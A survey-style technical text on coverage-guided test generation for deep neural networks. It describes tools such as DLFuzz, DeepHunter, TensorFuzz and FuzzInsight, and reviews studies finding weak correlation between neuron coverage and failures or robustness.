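A test generator can search for inputs that raise the score on a coverage criterion. Two kinds of generator that do this appeared in 2018. One follows DeepXplore and uses gradients to push chosen neurons above a threshold. The other changes inputs at random, as fuzzers for conventional software do, and keeps those that raise coverage. Both find many errors, but any program that alters enough images might do the same. Only some researchers ran the same generator without coverage, which is necessary to show that coverage helps.

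### DLFuzz: DeepXplore with one network

DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by comparing one network's answers on an original image and a changed copy. The changes are too small to see, so if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. The seed images have no labels, so the wrong answer may be the one for the original.

For each seed, DLFuzz tries to increase

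$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \;-\; c \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j$$

Here $c$ is the network's confidence in its original answer, the $c_i$ are its confidences in the $k$ next most likely classes, and the $n_j$ are the activations of $m$ chosen neurons. By default, $k$ is 4 and $m$ is 10.

The four-feature classifier from the earlier sections has only one other class, so without the neuron term the objective is $(1-p) - p$. Its gradient at the seed is (−0.859, 0.429, −0.215, −0.043), which points in the same direction as the loss gradient. If DLFuzz also increases the hidden neuron's activation, $x_4 - 0.45$, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the last component becomes +0.057. The search then raises feature 4, although lowering it would do more to change the classifier's answer.

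DLFuzz computes the gradient once per seed and applies it three times. If a mutated image raises coverage enough and stays close to the original, DLFuzz keeps it and mutates it again with a new gradient, so one original image can yield several tests.

Guo and colleagues tried four rules for choosing neurons: those that past tests activated often, those they activated rarely, those with the largest weights, and those closest to the threshold. The rules performed similarly, though the first raised coverage slightly more. This is odd because increasing the activation of a neuron that is already covered cannot add to coverage by itself. A possible reason is that inactive ReLU neurons have zero gradients, whereas increasing an active neuron's activation changes the image and may activate other neurons.

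On DeepXplore's six image networks, with 20 seeds each, DLFuzz generated 135% to 585% more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with 80% to 97% smaller perturbations. Neuron coverage was only 1.1% to 5.6% higher. The first two gains mostly follow from differences in the tools' design. For LeNet-1, DeepXplore produced 20 inputs, one per seed, while DLFuzz kept searching after its first success on a seed and produced 47. DLFuzz also favours small changes, whereas DeepXplore allows visible ones. No results are reported for $\lambda = 0$, so it is unclear whether raising neuron activations helped to find errors.

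### Adapt: learning which neurons to push

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, argue that no fixed rule for choosing neurons works well on every network. Their tool, Adapt, learns a rule while generating tests. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron is in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest 10%, and whether any test has activated it. A rule gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, and a neuron's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Adapt then tries to increase the activation of the ten highest-scoring neurons.

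Adapt starts with 100 random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. It then selects 50 strategies from the latest 300 records. It first takes the smallest group that together covers the most neurons, then adds the strategies that individually cover the most. To create each of 100 new strategies, it picks every weight at random from one of two selected strategies and adds a little noise. It repeats this cycle until time runs out.

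Lee and colleagues ran the neuron-selection rules of DeepXplore and DLFuzz in the same search loop, along with a rule that picks neurons at random. By their description, the loop computes its gradient from the chosen neurons alone, without class scores, so the comparison tests the selection rules more than the original tools. The table gives the results for VGG-19, with ten seeds, an hour per seed, and neuron coverage as the criterion. A "wrong answer" is a seed paired with an incorrect class.

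| Neurons chosen | Misclassified inputs per seed | Distinct wrong answers | Seeds with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Adapt | 5,301 | 265 | 10 of 10 |
| Most often activated (DLFuzz) | 4,713 | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| By three DLFuzz rules in turn | 2,131 | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| At random | 1,135 | 56 | 6 of 10 |
| Not yet activated (DeepXplore) | 695 | 25 | 5 of 10 |

Adapt covered 67.8% of the neurons, and the next best method, the three DLFuzz rules in turn, covered 49.5%.

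Choosing the most often activated neurons produced thousands of misclassified images but only nine distinct wrong answers, which shows that a count of failures can be misleading. On LeNet-4, with top-k coverage as the criterion, this strategy averaged 1,080 misclassified inputs per seed across 20 seeds, but all of them came from one seed and were assigned the same wrong class.

Lee and colleagues conclude that coverage is closely related to the variety of wrong answers but not to the number of misclassified inputs. On VGG-19, the methods ranked in the same order by neuron coverage as by variety. This is some evidence that coverage measures something useful, but it comes from only six methods. Also, a method that moves images in many different directions could raise both numbers without one causing the other.

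With neuron coverage as the criterion, DeepXplore's strategy of targeting unactivated neurons found fewer misclassified inputs than choosing neurons at random on all four networks. On VGG-19, Adapt learned to avoid neurons that no test had activated. Zero gradients at these neurons would explain both results.

### DeepHunter: mutation without gradients

Fuzzers such as AFL have found many bugs in conventional software, and Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted the method to neural networks. DeepHunter starts with a queue of correctly classified images, grouped into batches, and repeats these steps:

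1. Pick a batch from the queue, with a preference for those it has picked less often.
2. Sample some images from the batch and decide how often to mutate each one. Images that have changed little so far get more mutations.
3. Apply a random transformation. It can change the brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image.
4. Reject the mutant if it exceeds the validity limit described below.
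5. If the network's answer has changed, save the mutant as a failure and do not mutate it further.
6. Put the other mutants in a new batch, and add the batch to the queue if it raises coverage.

The validity limit has two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A mutation that changes less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels may change them by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than $\beta \times 255$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a mutation of an MNIST digit may change up to 15 pixels freely, or any number of pixels by less than 51 brightness levels each. Shifting or rotating an image changes many pixels without altering its content, so DeepHunter allows one such transformation per image and measures later changes from the result.

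These example values come from MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing 源代码* (2019), the source code of a fuzzer that Huawei based on DeepHunter. A comment describes the limit correctly, but the code reverses the two cases. It accepts any image in which more than 2% of the pixels have changed, and applies the limit of 51 only when fewer have. It also compares each mutant with its parent instead of with the original image, so changes can build up over several rounds. A tester who relies on this check could count unrecognisable images as failures.

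Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours with each of six criteria on seven networks. Five of the criteria are NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC from the previous sections. The sixth, bottom-k neuron coverage (BKNC), counts the neurons that have been among the least active in their layer.

| Criterion | Average coverage, before → after | Failures found, all networks |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 28.3% → 33.9% | 19,500 |
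| KMNC | 28.8% → 75.8% | 34,600 |
| NBC | 0.4% → 10.8% | 49,000 |
| SNAC | 0.2% → 12.3% | 49,400 |
| TKNC | 41.4% → 45.6% | 49,500 |
| BKNC | 28.2% → 32.2% | 54,200 |

Test generation guided by KMNC raised coverage by far the most, but it found fewer failures than generation guided by four of the other criteria. Generation guided by BKNC found the most failures, although it raised coverage by only four percentage points. The criteria use different scales, so the rises are not strictly comparable, but a large rise in coverage does not guarantee that many failures will be found.

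DeepHunter found no failures when it used NC on ResNet-20. After 24 batches, no mutant raised coverage, so the queue stopped growing. Every later mutant was a single transformation of an image already in the queue, and Xie and colleagues explain that one transformation within the limits they set rarely caused an error. The criterion therefore affects both how far DeepHunter can move from the original images and which kinds of behaviour it explores.

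### TensorFuzz: coverage as distance

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) wanted a coverage criterion for *TensorFuzz* that would work for any network design, including those without ReLU neurons or distinct layers. TensorFuzz stores a list of activations for each input in its queue. A mutated input adds coverage if its list is more than a distance $L$ from the nearest stored list. The tester chooses which activations to store, and Odena and Goodfellow often got good results with only the logits or the layer before them.

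Suppose a network has two logits, the queue contains one input with logits (2, 0), and $L$ is 1. TensorFuzz discards a mutant with logits (2.5, 0.5), because it is only 0.71 away. It keeps a mutant with logits (4, 1), which is 2.24 away, and later mutants must then be more than 1 away from both inputs. The resulting coverage is a count of distinct states, not a percentage, and it depends heavily on $L$. In *DeepSmartFuzzer*, Demir, Eniser and Sen (2020) found the original distance so small for their MNIST and Cifar-10 networks that every small mutation could count as new.

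Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments:

- They trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe loss calculation that could produce invalid numbers. TensorFuzz found such an input in all ten runs, and random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.
- They rounded another classifier's 32-bit numbers to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz found disagreements near about 70% of the images it tried, while random search found none with the same number of mutations.
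- They looked for starting texts that would make a small language model produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got six of the words and random search got one. Both made the model repeat words.

Fuzzing suits the invalid-number experiment because no obvious gradient leads towards an invalid number. TensorFuzz is much less suited to finding misclassifications under a small perturbation budget, because it mutates images by adding random noise, which seldom fools a classifier when the noise is weak. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, TensorFuzz tried more mutants than Adapt but found no misclassified input in any of eight settings.

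### Does coverage find the errors?

In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a later description of DeepHunter, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared the tool with and without coverage guidance, which the 2018 experiments had not done. They ran it on LeNet-4 for 2,000 rounds with each setting. It found 390 errors without guidance and between 1,124 (KMNC) and 2,096 (NC) with guidance.

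The extra errors may not be due to coverage guidance, because the paper does not say whether the unguided version puts its mutants back in the queue. If it doesn't, each of its tests is one step from an original image, while the guided version can combine several transformations, so the extra errors could come from larger changes. A better control would add the same number of mutants to the queue but choose them at random. The same uncertainty applies to the random searches in the TensorFuzz experiments.

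The way the fuzzer picked seeds from the queue also had a large effect. With NC guidance throughout, DeepHunter found 2,096 errors when it favoured seeds it had rarely picked, 2,030 when it picked seeds uniformly at random, and only 680 when it favoured recent mutants, as TensorFuzz does. The paper also suggests that NC tends to find more errors than other criteria, but the evidence comes from LeNet-4. In the 2018 experiments, NC had also done best on LeNet-4 but had found no errors on ResNet-20.

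Some later work tried to raise coverage more efficiently. Demir and colleagues replaced random mutation with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. At each step, the search selects one of nine regions of the image and a transformation to apply there, and the reward is the gain in coverage. On their Cifar-10 network, about 1,000 new inputs raised NC by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for their version of DeepHunter. They did not report how many errors the inputs caused, so the benefit for testing is unknown. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists other variants, including a fuzzer based on genetic algorithms and tools for recurrent networks and code search.

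Zhang and Sui (2026) sped up the fuzzing loop in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*. Their fuzzer handles many seeds in parallel, each with its own limits, and can choose mutation directions at random or with FGSM or PGD. To handle features on different scales, it sets each feature's step to a fixed share of that feature's allowed range. With a share of 0.1, a feature that may vary by 2 moves in steps of 0.2, and one that may vary by 0.01 moves in steps of 0.001. The fuzzer processed up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a one-at-a-time version and found up to four times as many violations in the same time. Both versions used coverage, so the gain reflects speed and step sizes.

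### FuzzInsight: 84 configurations compared

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria in a fuzzer based on DeepHunter. It tested each criterion with three ways of picking seeds on four image datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Each run lasted up to 15,000 rounds and used transformations such as fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness.

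Three of the criteria were NC, KMNC and NBC. Three measured surprise: LSC, DSC, and MDSC, a version that takes into account how widely the training activations of a class vary in each direction. The last was latent space class dispersion (LSCD). To compute it, the tester averages the activations of each class's training inputs in one layer to get a centre $\mu_i$. LSCD is the average distance of the tests from the centre of their class, computed for each class and then averaged over the classes:

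$$\mathrm{LSCD}(T) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{x \in T_i}\lVert \alpha(x) - \mu_i \rVert$$

$C$ is the set of classes, $T_i$ the tests that belong to class $i$ and $\alpha(x)$ the activations for test $x$. In the one-neuron example from the previous section, the training outputs were 0, 0.6 and 2 for class A and 4 for class B, so the centres are 0.87 and 4. If the tests at 0.5, 0.7 and 3.2 belong to A and the test at 4.6 belongs to B, the average distances from the centres are 0.96 and 0.6, and LSCD is 0.78. Adding a class A test at 0.9 lowers it to 0.66. Unlike the other criteria, LSCD can therefore fall when a tester adds tests, and it has no value that indicates complete coverage.

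Inside the fuzzer, a mutant raises LSCD if it is farther from its class's centre than its parent was. Similarly, the surprise criteria require a mutant to be more surprising than its parent, but not to fill an empty bucket. These four criteria therefore steer the fuzzer towards unusual inputs rather than towards covering a range.

**Running time.** Averaged over the datasets, a run took 128 minutes with LSCD, 148 with LSC and 152 with MDSC. NC took about 18.6 hours, 8.71 times as long as LSCD, and KMNC took over two days. On CIFAR-100, KMNC took six and a half days and LSCD about two hours. LSCD is faster because it needs only one layer and one stored centre per class, whereas KMNC tracks 1,500 sections for every neuron.

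It is surprising that NC is so slow in the fuzzer, because in the *NPC* timings in the previous section, NC took only about a tenth as long as LSC for VGG-16 on Cifar-10. Those timings measured finished test sets, while a fuzzer must update its records after each mutation. Even so, comparing activations with a threshold is simple, so part of the difference may come from how the fuzzer implements it.

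Guiding test generation by a coverage criterion did not reliably produce the highest score on that criterion. On every dataset, the failures from the NC-guided runs had the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage of the seven sets. On CIFAR-100, LSCD guidance led to a KMNC of 79.8%, compared with 75.8% for KMNC guidance. These scores cover only the failing inputs, and the sets may differ in size, so the ranking is uncertain, but it gives no reason to spend computation on KMNC guidance.

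The runs produced about 1.5 million failing inputs. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures from one criterion and tested it on the failures from the others. Average accuracy on these failures rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and the choice of criterion made little difference. Accuracy started low because the fuzzer had selected inputs that the networks got wrong. The runs for every criterion also used the same seeds and transformations, so the gain may largely reflect that training on foggy and blurred images helps with other images of that kind.

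The seed selection rule mattered much more. TensorFuzz's rule found failures from only 7% of the original images, and DeepHunter's from 65%. Vekariya and colleagues' rule, which stops using an original image after 100 mutations, found them from 78%. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on the failures by 84 percentage points with their rule, 77 with DeepHunter's and 24 with TensorFuzz's. With TensorFuzz's rule, retraining also cut accuracy on the ordinary test images by 43 points.

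*FuzzInsight* reports no run without coverage guidance. Its results are a good reason to choose a criterion that needs less computation, but they cannot show that using it is better than using no criterion. If seven very different criteria lead to almost the same improvement, they may all be equally helpful, or the transformations and the variety of seeds may account for nearly all of the improvement. A run that kept mutants at random, with the same seeds and transformations, would help distinguish these explanations.

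## The first studies of whether coverage predicts failures, 2019 to 2023

Coverage-guided tools rest on the assumption that tests with higher coverage are more likely to expose failures. From 2019 onwards, researchers tested this assumption directly. Several groups built hundreds of test sets for the same network, measured each set's coverage and errors, and calculated how closely the two were related. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025 and describe the evidence linking coverage to a network's quality as discouraging.

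### The effect of test set size

A larger test set usually has higher coverage and more failures, simply because it contains more inputs. Coverage can therefore look like a good predictor when it predicts nothing. Imagine six random test sets for a network that errs on about 2% of its inputs:

| Test set | Inputs | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 38% | 2 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 3 |
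| C | 100 | 42% | 2 |
| D | 1,000 | 68% | 20 |
| E | 1,000 | 70% | 19 |
| F | 1,000 | 72% | 20 |

Most of the studies use a rank correlation for such data. Spearman's version ranks the sets once by coverage and once by failures, then measures how well the rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The six sets together have a strong correlation of 0.79, but the correlation is 0 among the three small sets and among the three large ones, so a tester limited to 1,000 tests would gain nothing by picking the set with the highest coverage.

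Inozemtseva and Holmes found in 2014 that code coverage in conventional software had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection among test sets of equal size. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues cite that result in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) as a parallel to their own findings on neural networks.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed how much the size of the test set had mattered in the earlier experiments with adversarial images. They began with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which reached 58.53% of the sections that KMNC counts in a ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's attack raised KMNC to 63.83%. Adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%. *DeepGauge* had treated increases from adversarial images as evidence for its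 criteria.

### Correlations at equal size

Chen and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment with nine networks for images, driving and speech. They made one adversarial version of every test input and drew 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs for each network and attack. The share of adversarial inputs in each set was random, anywhere from none to all. They measured seven criteria on every set and calculated Spearman's correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. Sets of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results. The experiments took more than six months on a 32-core workstation.

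The table shows some of the correlations for sets of 1,000. The adversarial inputs for the six image classifiers come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, those for the two driving networks come from blocking random parts of the picture, and those for the speech network come from a gradient attack on audio.

| Network and data | NC | KMNC | SNAC | LSC | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
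| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 | −0.34 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.74 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| DAVE-2, driving | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 | – |
| Chauffeur, driving | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 | – |
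| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Chen and colleagues call a correlation of 0.4 or higher moderate. Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, neuron coverage never reached that level. KMNC reached it once, TKNC twice, NBC three times and SNAC five times. The results hardly changed when they used the share of inputs that the network got wrong instead of the share of adversarial inputs.

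The direction of the relation also changes with how the images are altered. For DAVE-2, the correlation of neuron coverage was 0.19 when the altered images had blocked patches and −0.86 when they had different lighting. For Chauffeur, KMNC fell as patched images replaced ordinary ones, with an almost perfect negative correlation, perhaps because blocking part of the road removes details that make ordinary images differ from each other. A tester who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect therefore can't tell whether high or low coverage is better.

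SNAC and NBC did best with FGSM images. On ResNet-20, SNAC's correlation was 0.72 with FGSM images and 0.14 with images from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM, unlike the other attacks on images, doesn't try to keep the change small, so its images more easily push neurons outside their training range. This fits the *DeepGauge* results, where the boundary criteria also responded more to the size of the disturbance than to the error.

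Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) had offered an explanation for such weak correlations a year earlier, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. The criteria divide a network's possible activations into a huge number of small regions. LeNet-1 has only 52 neurons, but dividing each neuron's activation range into ten sections gives $10^{52}$ combinations, and the 10,000 MNIST test images can occupy at most 10,000 of them. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in this space, while natural inputs are very sparse. If so, a tester can find an adversarial example close to nearly any region, whether or not earlier tests have covered it, and reaching a new region is a poor predictor of errors.

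"Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading" (2019) concluded that the tests in earlier work had probably found errors because the search targeted adversarial examples, not because coverage was high. Guo and colleagues report that the paper also found no significant correlation between coverage under these structural criteria and the share of natural inputs that a network misclassifies.

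### Surprise coverage, the partial exception

Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC) had a moderate or stronger correlation on five of the nine networks, the best result for any criterion in the study. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing tests with the training data is more promising than counting which parts of the network the tests exercise. The distance-based version (DSC) worked on only two of the seven networks it applies to.

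The result depends heavily on the upper bound $U$, which testers have no rule for setting. Inputs whose surprise exceeds $U$ do not count toward coverage. Chen and colleagues had set $U$ to the largest surprise among all the test inputs. When they lowered it enough to exclude the most surprising tenth, the LSC correlation for FGSM images fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. A likely reason is that adversarial images make up much of the excluded tenth, so adding more of them leaves fewer inputs to fill the buckets.

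LSC failed on VGG-16 for a different reason. Many adversarial images had higher surprise values than ordinary ones, but their values were so close together that they fell into very few buckets. Converting surprise into coverage therefore lost the information that separated the two kinds of image. This supports the earlier suggestion that testers should use surprise to rank individual inputs.

Chen and colleagues also built test sets from natural inputs only, where the failures are ordinary misclassifications. Of the 61 correlations between coverage and error rate, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative. The highest correlation was 0.20, and the highest for LSC was 0.12.

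They attribute this to the small number of natural errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-100 network gets about 286 of every 1,000 test images wrong. The more general problem is that random sets of the same size all have similar error rates. For this network, nearly all sets of 1,000 would have between 257 and 315 errors, a range of about six percentage points, whereas the mixed sets ran from mostly correct answers to almost none. The experiment shows that coverage doesn't help choose between random sets of ordinary inputs, but it can't rule out a relation that would appear if the error rates varied more.

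Later studies give surprise coverage some support. Guo and colleagues report that Wang and co-workers (2024) found it a better indicator of natural errors than the criteria based on neuron outputs. Zenghui Zhou and co-workers (2025) replaced labels with metamorphic relations and counted how often a network violated them. Some coverage criteria correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations were not consistent across relations, datasets and test set sizes.

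### Adding coverage to an attack

The studies so far measured the coverage of inputs that researchers had made for other purposes. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead changed the generator so that it would raise coverage. They took PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack and added a term to the quantity that each attack minimises:

$$\lambda \sum_{l} D\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\; U\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input $x$, and $\mathrm{out}_l$ contains the activations of layer $l$. $U$ is a uniform distribution, in which every neuron in the layer is equally active. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far the activations are from $U$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack pushes them toward it.

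For example, the attack can raise coverage in the layer from the DeepXplore section, which has outputs 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. After scaling to the range from 0 to 1, two of the four neurons exceed a threshold of 0.2. If the attack changes the outputs to 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 3, the scaled values are 0, 0.28, 0.6 and 1, and three neurons exceed the threshold.

Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for driving. They compared neuron coverage at four thresholds with the share of images on which the attack succeeded. All the sets were the same size, so size could not produce a false correlation between the two. The comparison covered 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, eight of which have no reported value.

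Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and both came from a fully connected network with ten hidden layers under Carlini and Wagner's attack. For that network and attack, the correlation was 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 but −0.67 at a threshold of 0. Overall, 33 correlations were negative, and most were weak.

Harel-Canada and colleagues state in their summary that higher coverage leads to fewer defects detected. The correlations support a weaker conclusion, because the average correlation is between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight pairs of attack and threshold. The test sets also differ in $\lambda$ and in perturbation limit, and a looser limit can raise the success rate regardless of coverage.

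The effect of $\lambda$ is clearer. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images without the coverage term, 53% with $\lambda = 1$, and 35% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$. DeepXplore had also found fewer differences when it tried to raise coverage. Some loss is expected, because any second goal competes with the first. Testing whether coverage is a worse second goal than others would require giving the attack an unrelated extra term of similar strength.

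The term raises coverage by evening out the activations for each image separately, regardless of which neurons earlier images have covered. DeepXplore instead targets neurons that are still uncovered, so its tests should complement each other. The results of Harel-Canada and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against using high neuron coverage as a sign of a good test set than against every method of increasing it.

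They also examined two other properties. The first was how natural the images looked, measured with two automatic scores from research on image generators. One score is higher when an image classifier recognises the images clearly and finds many classes among them. The other measures how much the images' features differ from those of the original images. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, one was strong and linked higher coverage to more natural images, while 44 linked higher coverage to less natural ones. Later research studied the validity of generated inputs as a separate subject.

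The second property was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. If $p_c$ is the share of tests that the network assigns to class $c$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes, the evenness is

$$-\frac{\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c}{\ln |C|}$$

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured how evenly a network's answers were spread across the classes. A set of digit images scores 1 if the network gives each of the ten answers equally often, and 0.30 if half of the answers are "3" and half are "8". Of the 64 correlations between this score and coverage, three were strong and positive, and 21 were negative. They found that some classes activate more neurons than others by default, so an attack designed to raise coverage pushes images towards those classes.

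They warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, because a simple attempt to raise it can make the tests worse in other ways, though they do not call the measure useless.

### Coverage-guided and gradient-guided generators

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter with PGD, which ignores coverage. PGD was better at finding errors and at producing examples that made the network more robust after retraining.

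Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study on four datasets. They added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more generators, and changed the retraining procedure to resemble normal development more closely. The gradient-based methods again found more errors than the coverage-guided ones (p < 0.001). Examples that raised coverage were no better for retraining than others.

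This helps someone choose a tool, but it is weak evidence about coverage. PGD calculates which change to each pixel will increase the loss, while DeepHunter tries random transformations, so PGD should do better even if coverage is a good guide to failures. Comparing the same generator with and without coverage guidance would be stronger evidence, but few studies have done so. Guo and colleagues count 36 studies of test generation that report the number or proportion of failing inputs, but only eight that examined the effect of coverage guidance.

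One result did favour the coverage-guided tools. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on gradient-based adversarial examples, a common way of making them more robust, and found that this did not repair the errors the coverage-guided method had exposed. They suggested that this was because a coverage-guided fuzzer can apply transformations for which it has no derivative, whereas a gradient method is limited to changes it can differentiate, such as small adjustments to pixel values.

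Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-guided methods to the kinds of change that gradient methods can make. Retraining still did not repair the errors these methods found, so the extra transformations cannot be the only reason.

Coverage-guided fuzzers find some failures that gradient methods miss, so a tester may want to use both. It is less clear whether the coverage guidance helps find these failures, because random mutation alone might also find errors of this kind.

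### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

After testing, developers usually improve a neural network by adding the failing inputs to its training data and training it again, whereas a programmer would fix the line of code that caused the failure. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether tests that raise coverage lead to more robust networks.

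The researchers trained 25 networks from four architecture families, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network with FGSM, JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's method, then retrained it separately with the images from each attack. This produced 75 more networks, for a total of 100. The experiment took over 6,100 GPU hours.

They measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input can move before the network's answer could change, so higher is better. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so lower is better. They compared these measures with coverage using Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of networks:

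$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The first experiment measured the coverage of the standard test images on every network. Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. A value of −0.29 means that in about 65% of pairs, the network with higher coverage was less robust. Only SNAC correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and it did so weakly and only on CIFAR-10.

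These figures give little guidance on choosing tests, because the test images were always the same and only the networks varied. A wide network and a deep one may have different coverage on the same images because of their designs. At most, the figures show that a developer should not take high coverage on a standard test set as a sign of a robust network.

In the second experiment, which is more relevant to testing, Dong and colleagues measured how much adversarial images raised coverage when added to the test set, and how much more robust the network became after retraining with such images. The two were unrelated for every criterion except TKNC, where larger gains in coverage were associated with smaller gains in the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. The number of added images varied because some attacks succeeded more often than others. On MNIST, JSMA fooled the VGG networks in 25% of attempts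 and FGSM in 81%. Part of each gain in coverage therefore reflects the number of images added rather than their kind.

Gains in robustness did correlate with how well the retrained network preserved the original's behaviour on ordinary images, moderately so on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues note that retraining can produce a network quite different from the original, so adding a failing input to the training data doesn't guarantee a repair the way fixing a line of code does. They also found that results varied between network designs, with the GoogLeNet family often showing the opposite pattern to the LeNet and VGG families.

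According to Guo and colleagues, Zheng and co-workers (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and measures of individual and group fairness either.

### What predicted errors better

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect deliberately inserted faults. The tester makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the tests can distinguish from the original. For a neural network, the tester might mislabel some of the training data or change the training settings. If the tests detect 15 of 20 mutants, the mutation score is 0.75.

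Guo and colleagues report that Jahangirova and Tonella (2020) compared mutation scores with neuron coverage and surprise adequacy on test sets with different error rates. The mutation scores responded more to the errors, but they have an advantage because they depend on the network's answers, while coverage uses only its internal activations. Mutation scores can also take a lot of computation, since some kinds of mutant require training a new network. Existing ways of making mutants often don't account for how varied the inputs are.

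Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for a predictor that doesn't need access to the network at all. They tried three measures of how varied a set of images is, and one of them, geometric diversity, worked well. The VGG-16 feature lists that they also used to group failures form the rows of a matrix $V$, with one row per image. The diversity of the set is

$$G = \det(V V^{\mathsf{T}})$$

This is the square of the volume that the feature lists span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the value is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first image's, it is 0.36. If both images have the same features, it is 0.

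The study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of what a tester wants to know, because it used natural inputs and estimated the number of distinct faults with the clustering method from the first section. More diverse test sets consistently exposed more faults across datasets and networks, and diversity predicted faults more reliably than any of the coverage criteria.

The comparison favors diversity because the clusters and the diversity measure rely on the same features. A set of images with very different features will be spread over more regions of the feature space, so it is more likely to hit several clusters. The result still has some value, since retraining had given some evidence that the images in a cluster share a cause, but it would be more convincing if faults were defined without VGG-16. The study also covers only images.

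The network's own uncertainty is even easier to measure. DeepGini, one widely used score, is computed from the probabilities $p_i$ that the network gives to the classes:

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

An input with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 scores 0.04, while the seed of the four-feature classifier, with 0.688 and 0.312, scores 0.43. The tester checks the highest-scoring inputs first. Guo and colleagues report that in a study by Wei Ma and co-workers (2021), uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification and was better than coverage for choosing retraining data. Weiss and Tonella (2022) also found that DeepGini did better overall than coverage-based methods when judged on running time, test ordering and the benefit of retraining.

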